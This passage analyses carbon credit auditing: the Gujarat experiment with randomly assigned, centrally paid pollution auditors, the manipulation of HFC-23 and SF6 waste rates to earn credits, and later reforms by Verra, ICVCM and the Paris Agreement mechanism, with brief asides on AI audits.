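The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and backchecks, because every plant under the new rules got all three. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor still can't afford to take measurements if the fee is too low. Without backchecks, the auditor can pocket a higher fee, and backchecks may achieve little if plants can still choose a lenient firm. This is plausible economic reasoning, but the experiment did not test it.

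The bonus began a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors fell gradually during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that auditors had still been under-reporting in the first year. But the researchers also showed each auditor how its first-year readings had scored and drew new assignments for the second year. Either change could explain part of the increase.

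Backchecks may matter too. Auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise backcheck.

Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence from other fields. Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In Buenos Aires, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. So who pays seems to matter, and paying more may not help much unless somebody checks the work.

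The experiment provides less evidence about honest bias, the second cause that Giles and Coglianese identify in carbon auditing. Measuring particulates in a chimney leaves little room for interpretation, and an auditor who reports a reading that nobody took knows it is false. The experiment shows that new incentives can reduce fabrication, but not that they would make an auditor more sceptical of a wind farm's profit forecast.

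### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and took effect only in 2015. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors' work would be double-checked. According to 3ie, that had not happened by 2019.

| | Experiment | Gujarat's scheme from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Random, by software |
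| Fee | Flat rate from a central pool | Fixed in advance, charged to the plant |
| Backchecks | 20% of readings | None on site by 2019; officials read the reports instead |
| Accuracy bonus | In the second year | Not among the researchers' recommendations |

A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, kept it from adopting the rest.

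Nobody repeated the experiment on this reduced version, but later evidence is discouraging. CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the national government's auditor, examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six included a calculation of a plant's total air pollution emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The regulator was also overstretched. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of industrial permits it had granted more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter.

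This suggests that assigning auditors at random is not enough when few people check what they submit. It does not show that random assignment failed, because the sample was small and included power stations and refineries, whereas about nine in ten plants in the experiment were textile factories. The chapter also does not compare the reports with those from before 2015.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but decided against them. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. But they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which seems to let companies choose their own auditors.

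### Renoster's proposals and Verra's objections

Renoster, a company that rates carbon credits, proposed something close to the Gujarat design in its 2024 report *Fixing Verra*. As Mongabay summarises it, carbon auditors would come from a pool and receive projects at random, much as American courts assign judges to cases. A global fund would pay them, and they would earn bonuses for finding overclaimed credits. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. also called for auditors to be selected at random from a qualified pool.

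In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings matched an independent measurement. Renoster's bonus instead rewards an auditor for each overclaimed credit found. This gives the auditor a reason to find too many, just as an auditor hired by the seller has a reason to find too few. Somebody would have to check the findings before paying the bonus.

Verra's reply to Renoster, *Building on Strengths, Addressing Challenges*, rejected random assignment of auditors for two reasons. First, accreditation rules require an auditor to plan the work with the client and confirm that it has the time and the right staff before accepting a job. If the assigned firm declined, Verra would have to keep asking until another accepted. Second, Verra pointed out that audits often need local experts, and that a firm with nobody in the region could cost twice as much as a local one.

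The first problem looks solvable. In Gujarat, the researchers asked at the start of each year which firms wanted work, then allocated plants according to how many certified teams each firm had. More firms volunteered than they needed. ERS, a registry for restoration projects, already selects auditors itself, according to its *Validation and Verification Process*. It sends a project summary to several firms and chooses among those that accept, based on their availability, local knowledge, past performance and daily rates. The project developer doesn't choose the auditor, although the selection isn't random.

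Verra's point about local expertise is stronger. A lottery could be limited to firms with suitable local staff, but so few auditors are approved that some draws might have only one or two entrants, and the project developer could guess who would get the job.

The cost of random assignment matters more for small projects. If an audit costs $50,000 and random assignment doubles that, a project with 500,000 credits pays an extra 10 cents per credit, which seems a fair price for a more trustworthy audit. A village project with 5,000 credits pays an extra $10 per credit, which could easily make it unviable. Small projects would need an exemption or a subsidy from the common fund. Gujarat's reform also nearly doubled the audit fee, but part of the increase paid for measurements that auditors should already have been taking.

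ICVCM published its working group's recommendations in July 2026. The group, which included Verra, project developers and carbon auditors, discussed having registries pay auditors but did not recommend it. The group considered fixed fees inappropriate because a flat rate could leave too little money for complicated audits. This is a reasonable objection to a single flat fee, but a registry could set higher fees for projects that are harder to audit.

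Instead, the group recommended limiting how often the same auditor can return to a client and making larger payments before the auditor reaches its conclusion. It also recommended, sensibly, that project developers be barred from changing auditors while the first one's findings remain unresolved. But Gujarat's old rules already limited consecutive audits, and 29% of readings were still false reports of compliance. Early payment protects the auditor's fee for the current job, but the auditor could still lose the next one.

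Duflo and colleagues add that reassigning auditors every year may work poorly for complicated clients, because each new auditor has to learn the business. Longer assignments could solve this problem, which also matters for any AI audit law that regulates who hires and pays the auditor.

The group was right that changing who pays the auditors doesn't remove every conflict of interest. If Verra paid them, they would depend on a registry with its own interest in issuing credits. Strict random audits could also drive project developers to rival registries. Gujarat's plants, by contrast, had no rival regulator to move to, and failing to submit an audit could in principle get a plant closed.

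### What a backcheck needs

Backchecks worked in Gujarat partly because the engineering college could repeat the auditor's measurements, sampling the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same methods. Some carbon claims can also be rechecked. A second auditor can revisit households with credited stoves or look for a rice project's ditches. Backchecks would have changed very little for the rainforest credits, because almost all of the error was in the baselines, which nobody can remeasure.

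Backchecks also work better when each auditor visits many similar sites. If a checker revisits one audit in five, an auditor who fakes 15 audits has a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) that none of them is rechecked, compared with 51% for an auditor who fakes three. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but that variation is unlikely to explain a pattern across many plants. Cookstove projects with thousands of households suit this method. A large forest project may get only one audit every few years, and its auditor may handle few others like it.

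Finally, the regulator has to be able to act on the results. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator ordered utilities to cut off about 10% of the plants in the sample at least once. It saved the harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why those plants cleaned up the most.

A second part of the experiment suggests that more checking alone may not be enough to reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to 3ie, gives preliminary results for plants that received about four government inspections a year instead of two. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. That does not fully explain why better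 audits worked, since an audit report was no closer to a penalty. The estimated reduction from extra inspections was about half that from the audit reform, so the two results may differ less than they seem to.

Verra's most reliable penalty is to refuse to issue credits. Once it has issued them, it depends on the project developer to replace any bad ones, which had little success after the rice scandal. Backchecks would therefore be most useful to registries before they issue credits.

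## Industrial gas credits: good measurement and a bad incentive

Destroying HFC-23 was probably the easiest to check of all the emission reductions sold as credits. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick coatings. Under the Kyoto Protocol, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 projects in the Clean Development Mechanism had earned about 540 million credits by July 2015, roughly a third of the mechanism's total.

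The gas was easy to measure because it ran through a pipe, and auditors had only a few factories to visit. *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, a draft of the crediting rules from the UN's climate body (UNFCCC), requires two flow meters to measure the gas on its way to destruction, and the lower reading counts. An accredited body calibrates the meters every six months, and the plant tests the gas's purity every month. Munnings and colleagues cite tests in which incineration destroyed more than 99.996% of the gas.

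Additionality was simple too. Plants normally release HFC-23 into the air unless a law forbids it, and credits were the only income from abatement equipment that cost about $13.6 million to install.

Even so, a market-wide assessment by Probst and colleagues estimated that 68% of HFC-23 credits and only 16% of SF6 credits represented real emission reductions. Plants can incinerate both gases in much the same way. In both cases, the main problem was how much waste gas the plants produced before destroying it.

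### Waste worth more than the product

A plant that produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant has a waste rate of 3%. Each tonne of refrigerant then brings in:

*0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits*

At $10 each, those 351 credits are worth $3,510. The refrigerant itself sold in China for as little as 8,000 yuan (about $1,200) a tonne in 2008. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) puts the running cost of destruction at about 8 cents per credit, or $28 for all 351. China took 65% of the revenue in tax, but the remaining $1,230 or so still matched the price of the refrigerant. Credits sometimes sold for much more than $10, peaking above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016).

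Operators can change the waste rate by adjusting the process. A plant that could run at 1.5% but runs at 3% earns another $1,755 per tonne of refrigerant and spends about $14 destroying the extra gas, plus the cost of some wasted raw material. The meters record the extra gas accurately, and an honest auditor confirms the reading, but the reading does not show why the plant produced the gas. Similarly, metering an AI developer's chips cannot show whether a compute threshold encourages safer behaviour.

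The German research organisation Oeko-Institut warned in 2004 that the original rules would probably raise global emissions considerably. Later versions admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, so nobody could build a factory just to collect credits. They also limited what each plant could earn:

*maximum credits per year = 11,700 × eligible output × eligible waste rate*

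The eligible output was the plant's actual refrigerant production, capped at its highest annual production in the last three years up to 2004. The eligible waste rate was the plant's lowest annual rate in those years, capped at 3%.

Both limits relied on the plant's own history, and the UN had announced the scheme in 2003. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence from Wara (2008) that some plants increased their waste during the baseline years. One unusually busy year could raise the output limit, which used the highest figure, but not the waste limit, which used the lowest.

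### What plants did at the limit

Carbon Market Watch examined 163 monitoring reports from registered projects. Eleven plants kept their waste rates at or just above the limit, although most plants' rates had varied much more before the scheme. The rates at three others moved above and below the limit, so not every operator was managing its rate to earn credits.

The best evidence comes from two plants that used up their output limit early and then ran for a whole monitoring period without being able to earn credits. Both produced less waste per tonne of refrigerant during that period. The Changshu Haike plant in China could earn credits for waste of up to 1.64% of its refrigerant output. UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* reports that the plant's waste averaged 1.1% over five months from December 2008, while it made a normal amount of refrigerant. If the plant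 could have run at 1.1% all along, about 67% of its credits were real (1.1 ÷ 1.64).

Output also followed the limits. Another Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then slowed or shut down, and started again on the first day of the new crediting year. The UNFCCC counted twelve plants that stopped production on reaching the limit, which suggests that they made some of the refrigerant mainly for the credits. Maintenance could explain the shutdowns, since a plant would schedule it for the months when closing costs least, but it does not explain the lower waste rates.

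*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from the registered projects and also found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits. Lambert Schneider also co-wrote the main studies of the Russian plants and the market-wide assessment, so much of the evidence on these gases comes from one researcher. But the UN panel's reading of the monitoring reports supports the basic findings.

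The mechanism's Executive Board suspended credits while it investigated. Reuters Events reports that the Board found serious flaws in the rules but no misconduct by project developers, and then immediately issued millions of credits. Since the plants had stayed within the rules, an auditor would probably have had no violation to report.

### The Russian plants drop the limits

Russia is a better test because the limits disappeared on a known date. Two chemical plants, in Perm and the Kirov region, made both HCFC-22 and SF6, a gas used in electrical equipment. They earned credits through Joint Implementation, which let host countries approve their own projects. Only 3% of Joint Implementation credits came from projects with international oversight, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

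*Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two of the three Russian projects applied the UN's limits in 2008 and 2009. In June 2011 they changed how they calculated their credits, dropped the limits and backdated the change to January 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10. Waste generation jumped in the second quarter of 2011 to levels the plants had never reached, and stayed high.

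Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, so higher demand for the products cannot explain it. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated in a separate 2015 paper that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of the credits they earned for periods without the limits.

The auditing was also poor. The auditor DNV confirmed the original documents, which stated that both sites had destroyed some HFC-23 before the projects began, and Bureau Veritas confirmed the revised documents, which stated that they had destroyed none. Bureau Veritas also failed to object when the projects reported negative leaks, which are physically impossible, or when one project stopped reporting how much HFC-23 it generated. Better auditors would have caught these errors, but the extra waste would still have earned credits under the new rules.

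The Russian plants also explain most of the gap between 68% and 16%. The chemistry of HCFC-22 normally keeps the HFC-23 waste rate between about 1% and 4%, so operators have limited room to raise it. SF6 waste could rise much further. At Perm it reached 16.9% of useful output between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2% before the plant could earn credits. The UN climate science panel's default value is 0.2%. If 2% was the right baseline, 12% of the credits for that waste were real, and if it was 0.2%, only 1% were. Probst and colleagues averaged estimates based on plants' histories with estimates based on the default.

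Some of that SF6 may never have existed. The Perm SF6 project was drawn up in 2011 and 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008. Either the plant had been producing extra waste in the hope of future credits, or somebody later overstated the amount. The two Russian projects that covered SF6 claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, but Russia had reported at most 53 tonnes a year in its national inventory from 2000 to 2007. The companies did not respond to requests for comment from *Nature*, which first published the Scientific American report.

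The 68% figure for HFC-23 is less certain than the good metering might suggest. It is based on the two plants with uncredited periods and the Russian plants, and it ignores leakage. Changshu Haike also had an unusually low limit. If a plant with a 3% limit could have run at 1.1%, only 37% of its credits would be real. Older plants may not have been able to get that low, however.

### Reductions nobody paid for

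Munnings and colleagues argue that HFC-23 credits did little harm overall, because the limits also left real reductions uncredited. A plant that outgrew its historical output could destroy all its waste gas and receive credits for only part of it. They compared the credits that 12 projects in China and Mexico received with three forecasts of what the plants would have emitted without the scheme.

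| Forecast of emissions without credits | Credited but not real, tonnes of HFC-23 | Real but not credited, tonnes of HFC-23 | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | 72% |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | 86% |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | Over 99% |

Munnings and colleagues think the two effects probably nearly cancel out, as they do in the intermediate forecast. That forecast assumes that emissions would have grown by 4.6% a year until 2008 and then levelled off, as one expert on the industry suggested. It starts from each plant's emissions in 2002, so it does not allow for an operator cutting the waste rate as Changshu Haike did. Munnings and colleagues are right that critics should count the uncredited reductions, but their evidence that these made up for the bad credits is much weaker, because the result depends almost entirely on the choice of forecast.

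### A lower cap, a ban and a legal duty

The Executive Board later replaced the limits based on each plant's past waste rate with a standard rate of 1%. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%.

| Creditable waste rate | Where it applied | Credits per tonne of refrigerant | Value at $10 a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | First two versions of the rules | 468 | $4,680 |
| Up to 3% | Versions 3 to 5 | 351 | $3,510 |
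| 1% | Version 6 | 117 | $1,170 |
| 0.2% | Carbon Market Watch's proposal | 23 | $234 |

The 1% rate deals well with one of the two problems: even well-run plants produce more waste than that, so an operator who raises the waste rate earns nothing extra. But making more refrigerant would still pay, up to the output limit, because each tonne would earn $1,170 in credits, about what a tonne of refrigerant sold for in 2008. The 0.2% rate would have removed most of that incentive too, and the $234 in credits per tonne would still have covered the running cost of destroying the waste several times over.

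Nobody knows how well version 6 would have worked. Probst and colleagues report that most plants never used it because they had stopped claiming credits after demand collapsed.

Calel's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) doubted that the Board could solve the problem by threatening to withhold credits. Suppose a plant is worth running only if it gets credits, and its operator starts it despite the threat. The Board can then issue credits and have the gas destroyed, or refuse and see the gas released. Refusing is worse for the climate, so the operator expects the Board to give in. Calel concluded that if the Board could not make its threat believable, it might be better to pay for destruction directly through an international fund. The Board eventually cut the creditable rate, which Calel had thought unlikely, but by then the buyers were leaving.

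The largest buyers were in Europe, where companies used about 46 million HFC-23 credits in 2009, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010). New Zealand banned the credits in December 2012, and the EU stopped accepting them after April 2013. A ban on the buying side avoids Calel's problem, because governments do not have to decide plant by plant whether to let the gas escape.

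But the ban also took away the money for destroying the waste that plants would have produced anyway. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the credited plants could release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme. EIA, an environmental campaign group, reports that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019, equivalent to 254 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Newer plants that had never qualified for credits were also growing, so the record does not prove that the old plants turned off their incinerators, but it shows that the credits had not produced a lasting solution.

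Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, has required its parties to capture and destroy HFC-23. This legal duty gives plants no reason to produce extra HFC-23, but they can save money by secretly releasing some instead of destroying it. A meter on the incinerator's inlet would not measure that gas, so an inspector would also need to compare the metered amount with the amount the plant had generated. UNFCCC's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* had already built this comparison into the crediting rules.

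## Rules rewritten after the scandals

Most of the reforms since 2023 change who sets the baseline rather than who hires the auditor. Verra's project developers still select and pay the firms that audit them, as do developers in the UN's new market under the Paris Agreement. Those priorities are defensible, since an accurate audit achieves little if the baseline is wrong. But a company that reports irrigation ditches that don't exist still faces much the same checks, although its auditor now runs a greater risk of suspension.

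### One forecast for the whole region

Verra's VM0048 replaces the rulebooks that let rainforest projects write their own deforestation forecasts. Verra released it in November 2023 but had been working on it since 2020, well before the newspaper investigation, according to Trove Research's *Verra's new methodology for unplanned deforestation aims to silence the critics*. It applied to 79 of Verra's 92 forest protection projects at the time.

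*VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, explains how the method sets each project's baseline. Data providers working for Verra calculate how much forest a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or state, lost per year over the past decade. They then map the risk of clearing, using factors such as past deforestation and the distance to roads, rivers and towns. Finally, they divide the expected loss across the map according to risk, and a project's baseline is the share that falls inside its boundary.

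Suppose a province loses 10,000 hectares of forest a year and contains five projects. Under the old rules, each developer could pick its own reference region and forecast a loss of 3,000 hectares. Together they could claim to prevent 15,000 hectares of clearing, more than the whole province loses. Under VM0048, the five baselines and the expected losses in the rest of the province have to add up to 10,000.

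This caps the total, but individual baselines can still be wrong. Calyx notes that the maps often ignore how people use the land. A private forest with secure ownership may face little danger even at the edge of a farming frontier, but the map shows the same risk for it as for its neighbours, so its owner would have a good reason to sign up. California's regional averages had the same weakness, because owners could enrol forests that were already above average.

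The ten-year average is also too high wherever deforestation is falling. If annual clearing fell steadily from 15,000 hectares to 5,000, the average would be 10,000, twice the current rate. Verra assumes that few jurisdictions have falling deforestation. But Calyx says clearing has declined in parts of the Amazon, and five of the first six jurisdictions with final maps are Brazilian states in that region. Baselines now last six years instead of ten, so an inflated one stays in use for less time. Project developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare.

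Evidence on outcomes is thin, partly because the maps were late. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines* reported that none of the 13 maps originally planned was final, although Verra had expected the first in early 2025. By April 2026, Verra had still issued no credits under VM0048. Calyx compared 15 established Brazilian projects with the new maps and expects the projects to earn about 40% fewer credits on average, though some could lose 90% or more and a few could gain slightly.

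Earlier research estimated that only about 6% to 25% of rainforest credits were real. A 40% cut would raise that share only to between 10% and 42%, even if every cancelled credit was a bad one. This comparison is rough, because Calyx's average covers 15 projects in one country, and some Brazilian projects had done unusually well. But it is a reason to doubt that the new maps have removed most of the error.

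Calyx also found that the maps closely match its own assessments, and BeZero Carbon, a rival ratings agency, found the new baselines closer to its own. This is mildly reassuring, but Calyx's models use many of the same variables as the maps, so both could make the same mistake.

The transition rules are weaker than the method. Existing projects must switch at their next verification, but only once their jurisdiction's maps have been available for six months. A project that requests verification before then can use its old baseline for another round. Nine projects in Peru and three Brazilian states had requests pending in April, and Calyx expected only three of the projects to use the new maps. Some may have been unable to wait longer for the maps, but the rule clearly rewards projects that request verification early.

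### Comparison plots that keep growing

For projects that plant trees, Verra went further and replaced the forecast with a measurement. Under the main approach in Verra's *VM0047 Afforestation, Reforestation and Revegetation*, each project gets a set of control plots, which are similar pieces of land outside the project. At every verification, satellites measure how much the vegetation has grown in both. In simplified form:

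*credited carbon = carbon growth in the project × (1 − vegetation growth in the controls ÷ vegetation growth in the project)*

If the control plots grow 30% as much as the project, the project earns credits for the other 70% of its growth, and if they grow as much as the project, it earns none. A wet decade or a new farm subsidy affects the controls too, so the baseline adjusts without anyone having to predict such changes.

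This is close to how West and colleagues tested the rainforest credits, except that it happens before Verra issues the credits. The same objections therefore apply. Mitchard and colleagues showed how badly a comparison can go wrong when the control areas are in a different kind of landscape. Deciding where to look for controls still takes some judgement. Reforest'Action's *The Performance Benchmark in the Verra VM0047 Methodology* describes how the company first defines a "donor area" with similar legal, ecological and management conditions.

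Matching also cannot detect what a landowner intended. Two fields may have the same soil, rainfall and history, but one owner may have already ordered seedlings. If owners who planned to plant anyway are more likely to enrol, the control plots will understate how much would have grown without the credits. Better satellite images won't solve this problem, which is the same adverse selection that affected wind power.

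Verra (2026) approved the first credits under VM0047 in April, 230,120 of them for a project in Brazil. A related method for existing forests, VM0045, compares projects with plots from national forest inventories. Verra (2025) issued 18,326 credits under it to a project in the Appalachian mountains. Both designs are promising, but independent researchers have not yet had time to build a record of whether these credits are real.

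### A quality label for rulebooks

The Integrity Council (ICVCM) decides which methods qualify for its quality label. By January 2026 it had approved 38 methods and refused 22, according to its *Integrity Council announces assessment decisions on Reforestation, Improved Forest Management*. The table draws mainly on ICVCM's *Assessment Status*, which covers decisions up to August 2025, and on Calyx Global's *ICVCM CCP-label tracker* (2024).

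| Project type | Refused or left out | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rainforest protection | Verra's older methods, which Verra itself excluded | VM0048 |
| Cookstoves | A UN method for efficient stoves and Gold Standard's simplified method | Gold Standard's metered method, Verra's VM0050 and others |
| Household biogas | Two UN methods | A Gold Standard method for manure and biogas |
| Renewable energy | Eight older methods, including some for village mini-grids | Verra's newer VMR0017, in May 2026 |
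| SF6 | Replacing the gas in magnesium production | None listed |
| HFC-23 | Versions 1 to 5, judged "very unlikely" to meet the standard and put at the back of the queue | None listed |

These decisions are mostly consistent with the research. The first five versions of the HFC-23 rules let plants earn credits for extra waste, and cookstove projects that metered their fuel were over-credited far less than others. A buyer who bought only labeled credits would have avoided many of the worst ones.

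But ICVCM assesses rules rather than results, and it approved VM0048 in 2024, well over a year before that method could have produced a credit. Approving a method also doesn't establish that a project followed it. The Chinese rice projects broke the rules they were under, so better rules would not have caught them. Registries with the label also differ in who picks the auditor: Isometric and ERS pick it themselves, while Verra lets the project developer do so.

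The label also covers little of the market. About 105 million credits had qualified by January 2026, roughly 2% of all the credits the main issuers have ever created. Buyers had already used about half of the qualifying credits. ICVCM says most of its approvals were for new versions of methods, under which few credits had been issued. Its chief executive, Amy Merrill, told S&P Global that some large programmes had held back credits because they wanted to move projects to new methods first.

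Some approvals exclude most of the credits issued so far. ICVCM approved a Gold Standard rice method on condition that projects prove additionality in a particular way, but believed that none of the method's existing credits, about 50,000, met the condition. For an American forest method, it expected 2.7 million of 13.3 million credits to qualify immediately. Such conditions are a strength because they separate better credits from worse ones within one method, but they make the label harder for buyers to understand.

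### Stricter baselines under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism succeeded the Clean Development Mechanism, and its Supervisory Body has tried to build caution into every baseline. UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* allows a baseline to start from the cleanest technology that is available and affordable, the average of the best-performing 20% (or fewer) of comparable sites, or a site's actual or past emissions.

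The benchmark of top performers would remove much of the incentive that spoiled the HFC-23 credits, because a plant could not raise its own baseline much by running badly. If a method uses past emissions instead, the rules require a cut in the first year. The cut is whichever is larger:

- 10% of the expected emission reduction
- the baseline's margin of error, measured from the central estimate to the bottom of its 95% confidence interval

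The cut must then grow each year by at least 1% of baseline emissions. Suppose a factory has a baseline of 100,000 tonnes and emits 60,000 with the project, so the expected reduction is 40,000. The minimum cut in the first year is 4,000 tonnes, which leaves 36,000 credits. By the tenth year the minimum cut is 13,000 tonnes, which leaves 27,000 credits.

If the true baseline was only 65,000 tonnes, the project really saves 5,000 a year and, without any cut, would receive eight times as many credits as it should. With the minimum cuts, it receives about seven times as many in the first year and still more than five times as many in the tenth. A small fixed discount can correct small errors, but the baselines in the carbon scandals were often wrong by much more.

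The margin of error could matter far more. If the confidence interval extends 30% below the central estimate, the first-year baseline falls to 70,000 tonnes and the project gets 10,000 credits, only twice the number it should get. The rules require the calculation to include all causes of uncertainty. But a developer who profits from a narrow interval has an incentive to find one, so the method needs to leave developers little choice in how they calculate it.

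Critics on the other side want a solid justification for the 1% annual tightening, according to Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025). The figure does look arbitrary, and the tightening could eventually stop some good projects from earning any credits. The Supervisory Body can grant exemptions from the annual tightening, but not to baselines that use past emissions.

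### What happens when stored carbon escapes

The mechanism's rules on reversals, its term for losses of credited carbon, took effect in October 2025. According to UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies*, projects must report at least every one to five years, depending on project type and risk. If a report is missing, the rules treat the carbon as lost and the loss as avoidable. They also classify a loss as avoidable by default if it comes from a risk the project failed to identify in advance.

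The Paris rules do not let an owner choose to stay silent. An owner who stops reporting should at least trigger a formal loss. In California, by contrast, the loss from the Warm Springs fire was still unpublished five years later.

Project developers must also keep monitoring after they stop earning credits, until they can show that the remaining risk is negligible over a century. This rule may be hard to enforce if a developer stops responding, as happened in the rice scandal. If the developer no longer exists, the buffer pool will presumably have to cover the missing carbon.

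Whether the pool is big enough depends on a risk tool that sets each project's contribution. The UN had not finished that tool when it adopted the rules, so it could not yet show that the pool would avoid California's main mistake of requiring too few credits to cover fire risk. The rules are also more lenient than an earlier draft. IETA (2025), a trade association for the carbon market, welcomed the final version because it thought the draft would have excluded nature-based projects altogether.

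### Ratings that buyers pay for

Ratings agencies grade individual projects, much as credit agencies grade bonds. They earn most of their money from subscriptions, according to *Carbon Credit Rating Firms Seek to Boost Buyers Confidence*, and they sell reports to prospective buyers. Because the seller doesn't choose them, they avoid the main problem with having companies pay their own auditors.

However, they have some conflicts of interest. Sylvera, one of the largest, now supplies vegetation data that project developers can use for their VM0047 baselines, so it could end up rating credits that depend on its own data. BeZero reports that each step up its rating scale is associated with a price about 40% higher. At that rate, credits rated three steps higher sell for about 2.7 times as much, so developers have a lot to gain from influencing a rating. Buyers who already own credits also don't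 want them downgraded.

The agencies can also disagree badly. Perspectives Climate Group (2023) compared BeZero, Calyx, Renoster and Sylvera in a study that Carbon Market Watch commissioned. Sylvera put one forest protection project in the Amazon in Tier 1, a high grade, while BeZero gave it a C and Calyx a D (Trellis, *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims*). Sylvera responded that the company was only three years into its work.

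The article describes only three projects, too few to calculate how often the agencies agree, and they may agree more now. Some disagreements come from different definitions. Forliance's *Carbon Credit Ratings* explains that MSCI, another agency, counts benefits such as biodiversity in its main rating, whereas Sylvera and Calyx score them separately. But that can't explain why Sylvera and Calyx rated the Amazon project so differently.

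Buyers should not expect much better ratings for single projects, since academic teams that evaluated the same forests agreed only loosely on which were worst. Ratings seem more useful for judging whole categories. Sylvera had rated fewer than a third of forest protection projects as high quality. This was a much better warning than the auditors gave, because they had approved projects of every grade.

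### The files anyone could read

Outsiders found most of the errors that led to these reforms, relying heavily on documents that registries had already published. Researchers and campaigners used these documents to expose errors in the rainforest baselines, California's regional averages, the Chinese wind farm applications and the waste gas plants, sometimes by comparing the documents with satellite maps or government forest plots.

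Publishing these files has the best record of any design here at finding over-crediting, though it was a small reform and gets little attention in debates about who should pay auditors. The researchers did not need the seller's permission, and the seller could not replace them with someone more lenient. Several teams could also check the same projects and each other's analyses, which is how Mitchard and colleagues caught the calculation errors in West's work.

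The method depends on what registries disclose. Some of West's sites lacked enough published data to calculate credits, and Swinfield and colleagues could examine the reference regions of fewer than half their projects, although those regions were a major source of error. Requiring every project to publish its boundary, its reference region and the inputs to its forecast in a usable format would cost very little. *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets* (2024) warns of a market in which buyers cannot tell good credits from bad and trust collapses. Better disclosure would also help prevent this.

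Public data is also much better at finding errors than at fixing them. The studies mostly appeared years after the registries had issued the credits, and Verra said it could not rescind credits that had followed the rules of their time. Satellites also cannot see inside a kitchen, and it took a whistleblower to start the rice investigation. (Outsiders have no satellite view of an AI developer's internal tests either, so a similar check on AI safety claims would depend on what the company publishes.)

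### Are the newer credits better?

The evidence for these designs is uneven. The table sorts them by whether anyone has compared them with real outcomes.

| Design | Evidence by late 2026 | Does the seller still choose the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested against outcomes** | | |
| Public documents plus satellite or forest inventory data | Several teams found large errors that auditors had missed | Yes, but outsiders can check the work |
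| Metering the fuel that stoves use | Over-credited by 1.5 times, against an average of 9.2 for sampled stove projects | Usually |
| **Plausible but untested** | | |
| VM0048's shared baselines | Forecasts and comparisons with ratings agencies' models | Yes |
| VM0047's control plots | First credits in April 2026 | Yes |
| ICVCM's label | Its refusals match research on older methods, but its new approvals lack a track record | Depends on the registry |
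| Paris rules on baselines and reversals | Too new to judge | Yes |
| **Already shown weak** | | |
| Ratings as a verdict on a single project | Opposite grades for the same forest | Yes, but buyers pay for the rating |
| Letting projects postpone VM0048 | Most early applicants in the Calyx sample kept their old baselines | Yes |

Random assignment of auditors with backchecks has also been tested, in Gujarat's factories, but none of the new rulebooks requires it.

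Critics say that flawed projects continue under the new rules, relying mostly on individual cases. The Paris mechanism's first credits, announced in February, went to a cookstove project in Myanmar (UN Climate Change, *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement*, 2026). In October, more than 130 organisations asked the UN to suspend the credits and investigate (Global Forest Coalition, *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits*, 2026). Survival International objects that Verra has now re-certified a disputed Kenyan project for the second time (*Controversial carbon credits scheme in Kenya re-certified by Verra*).

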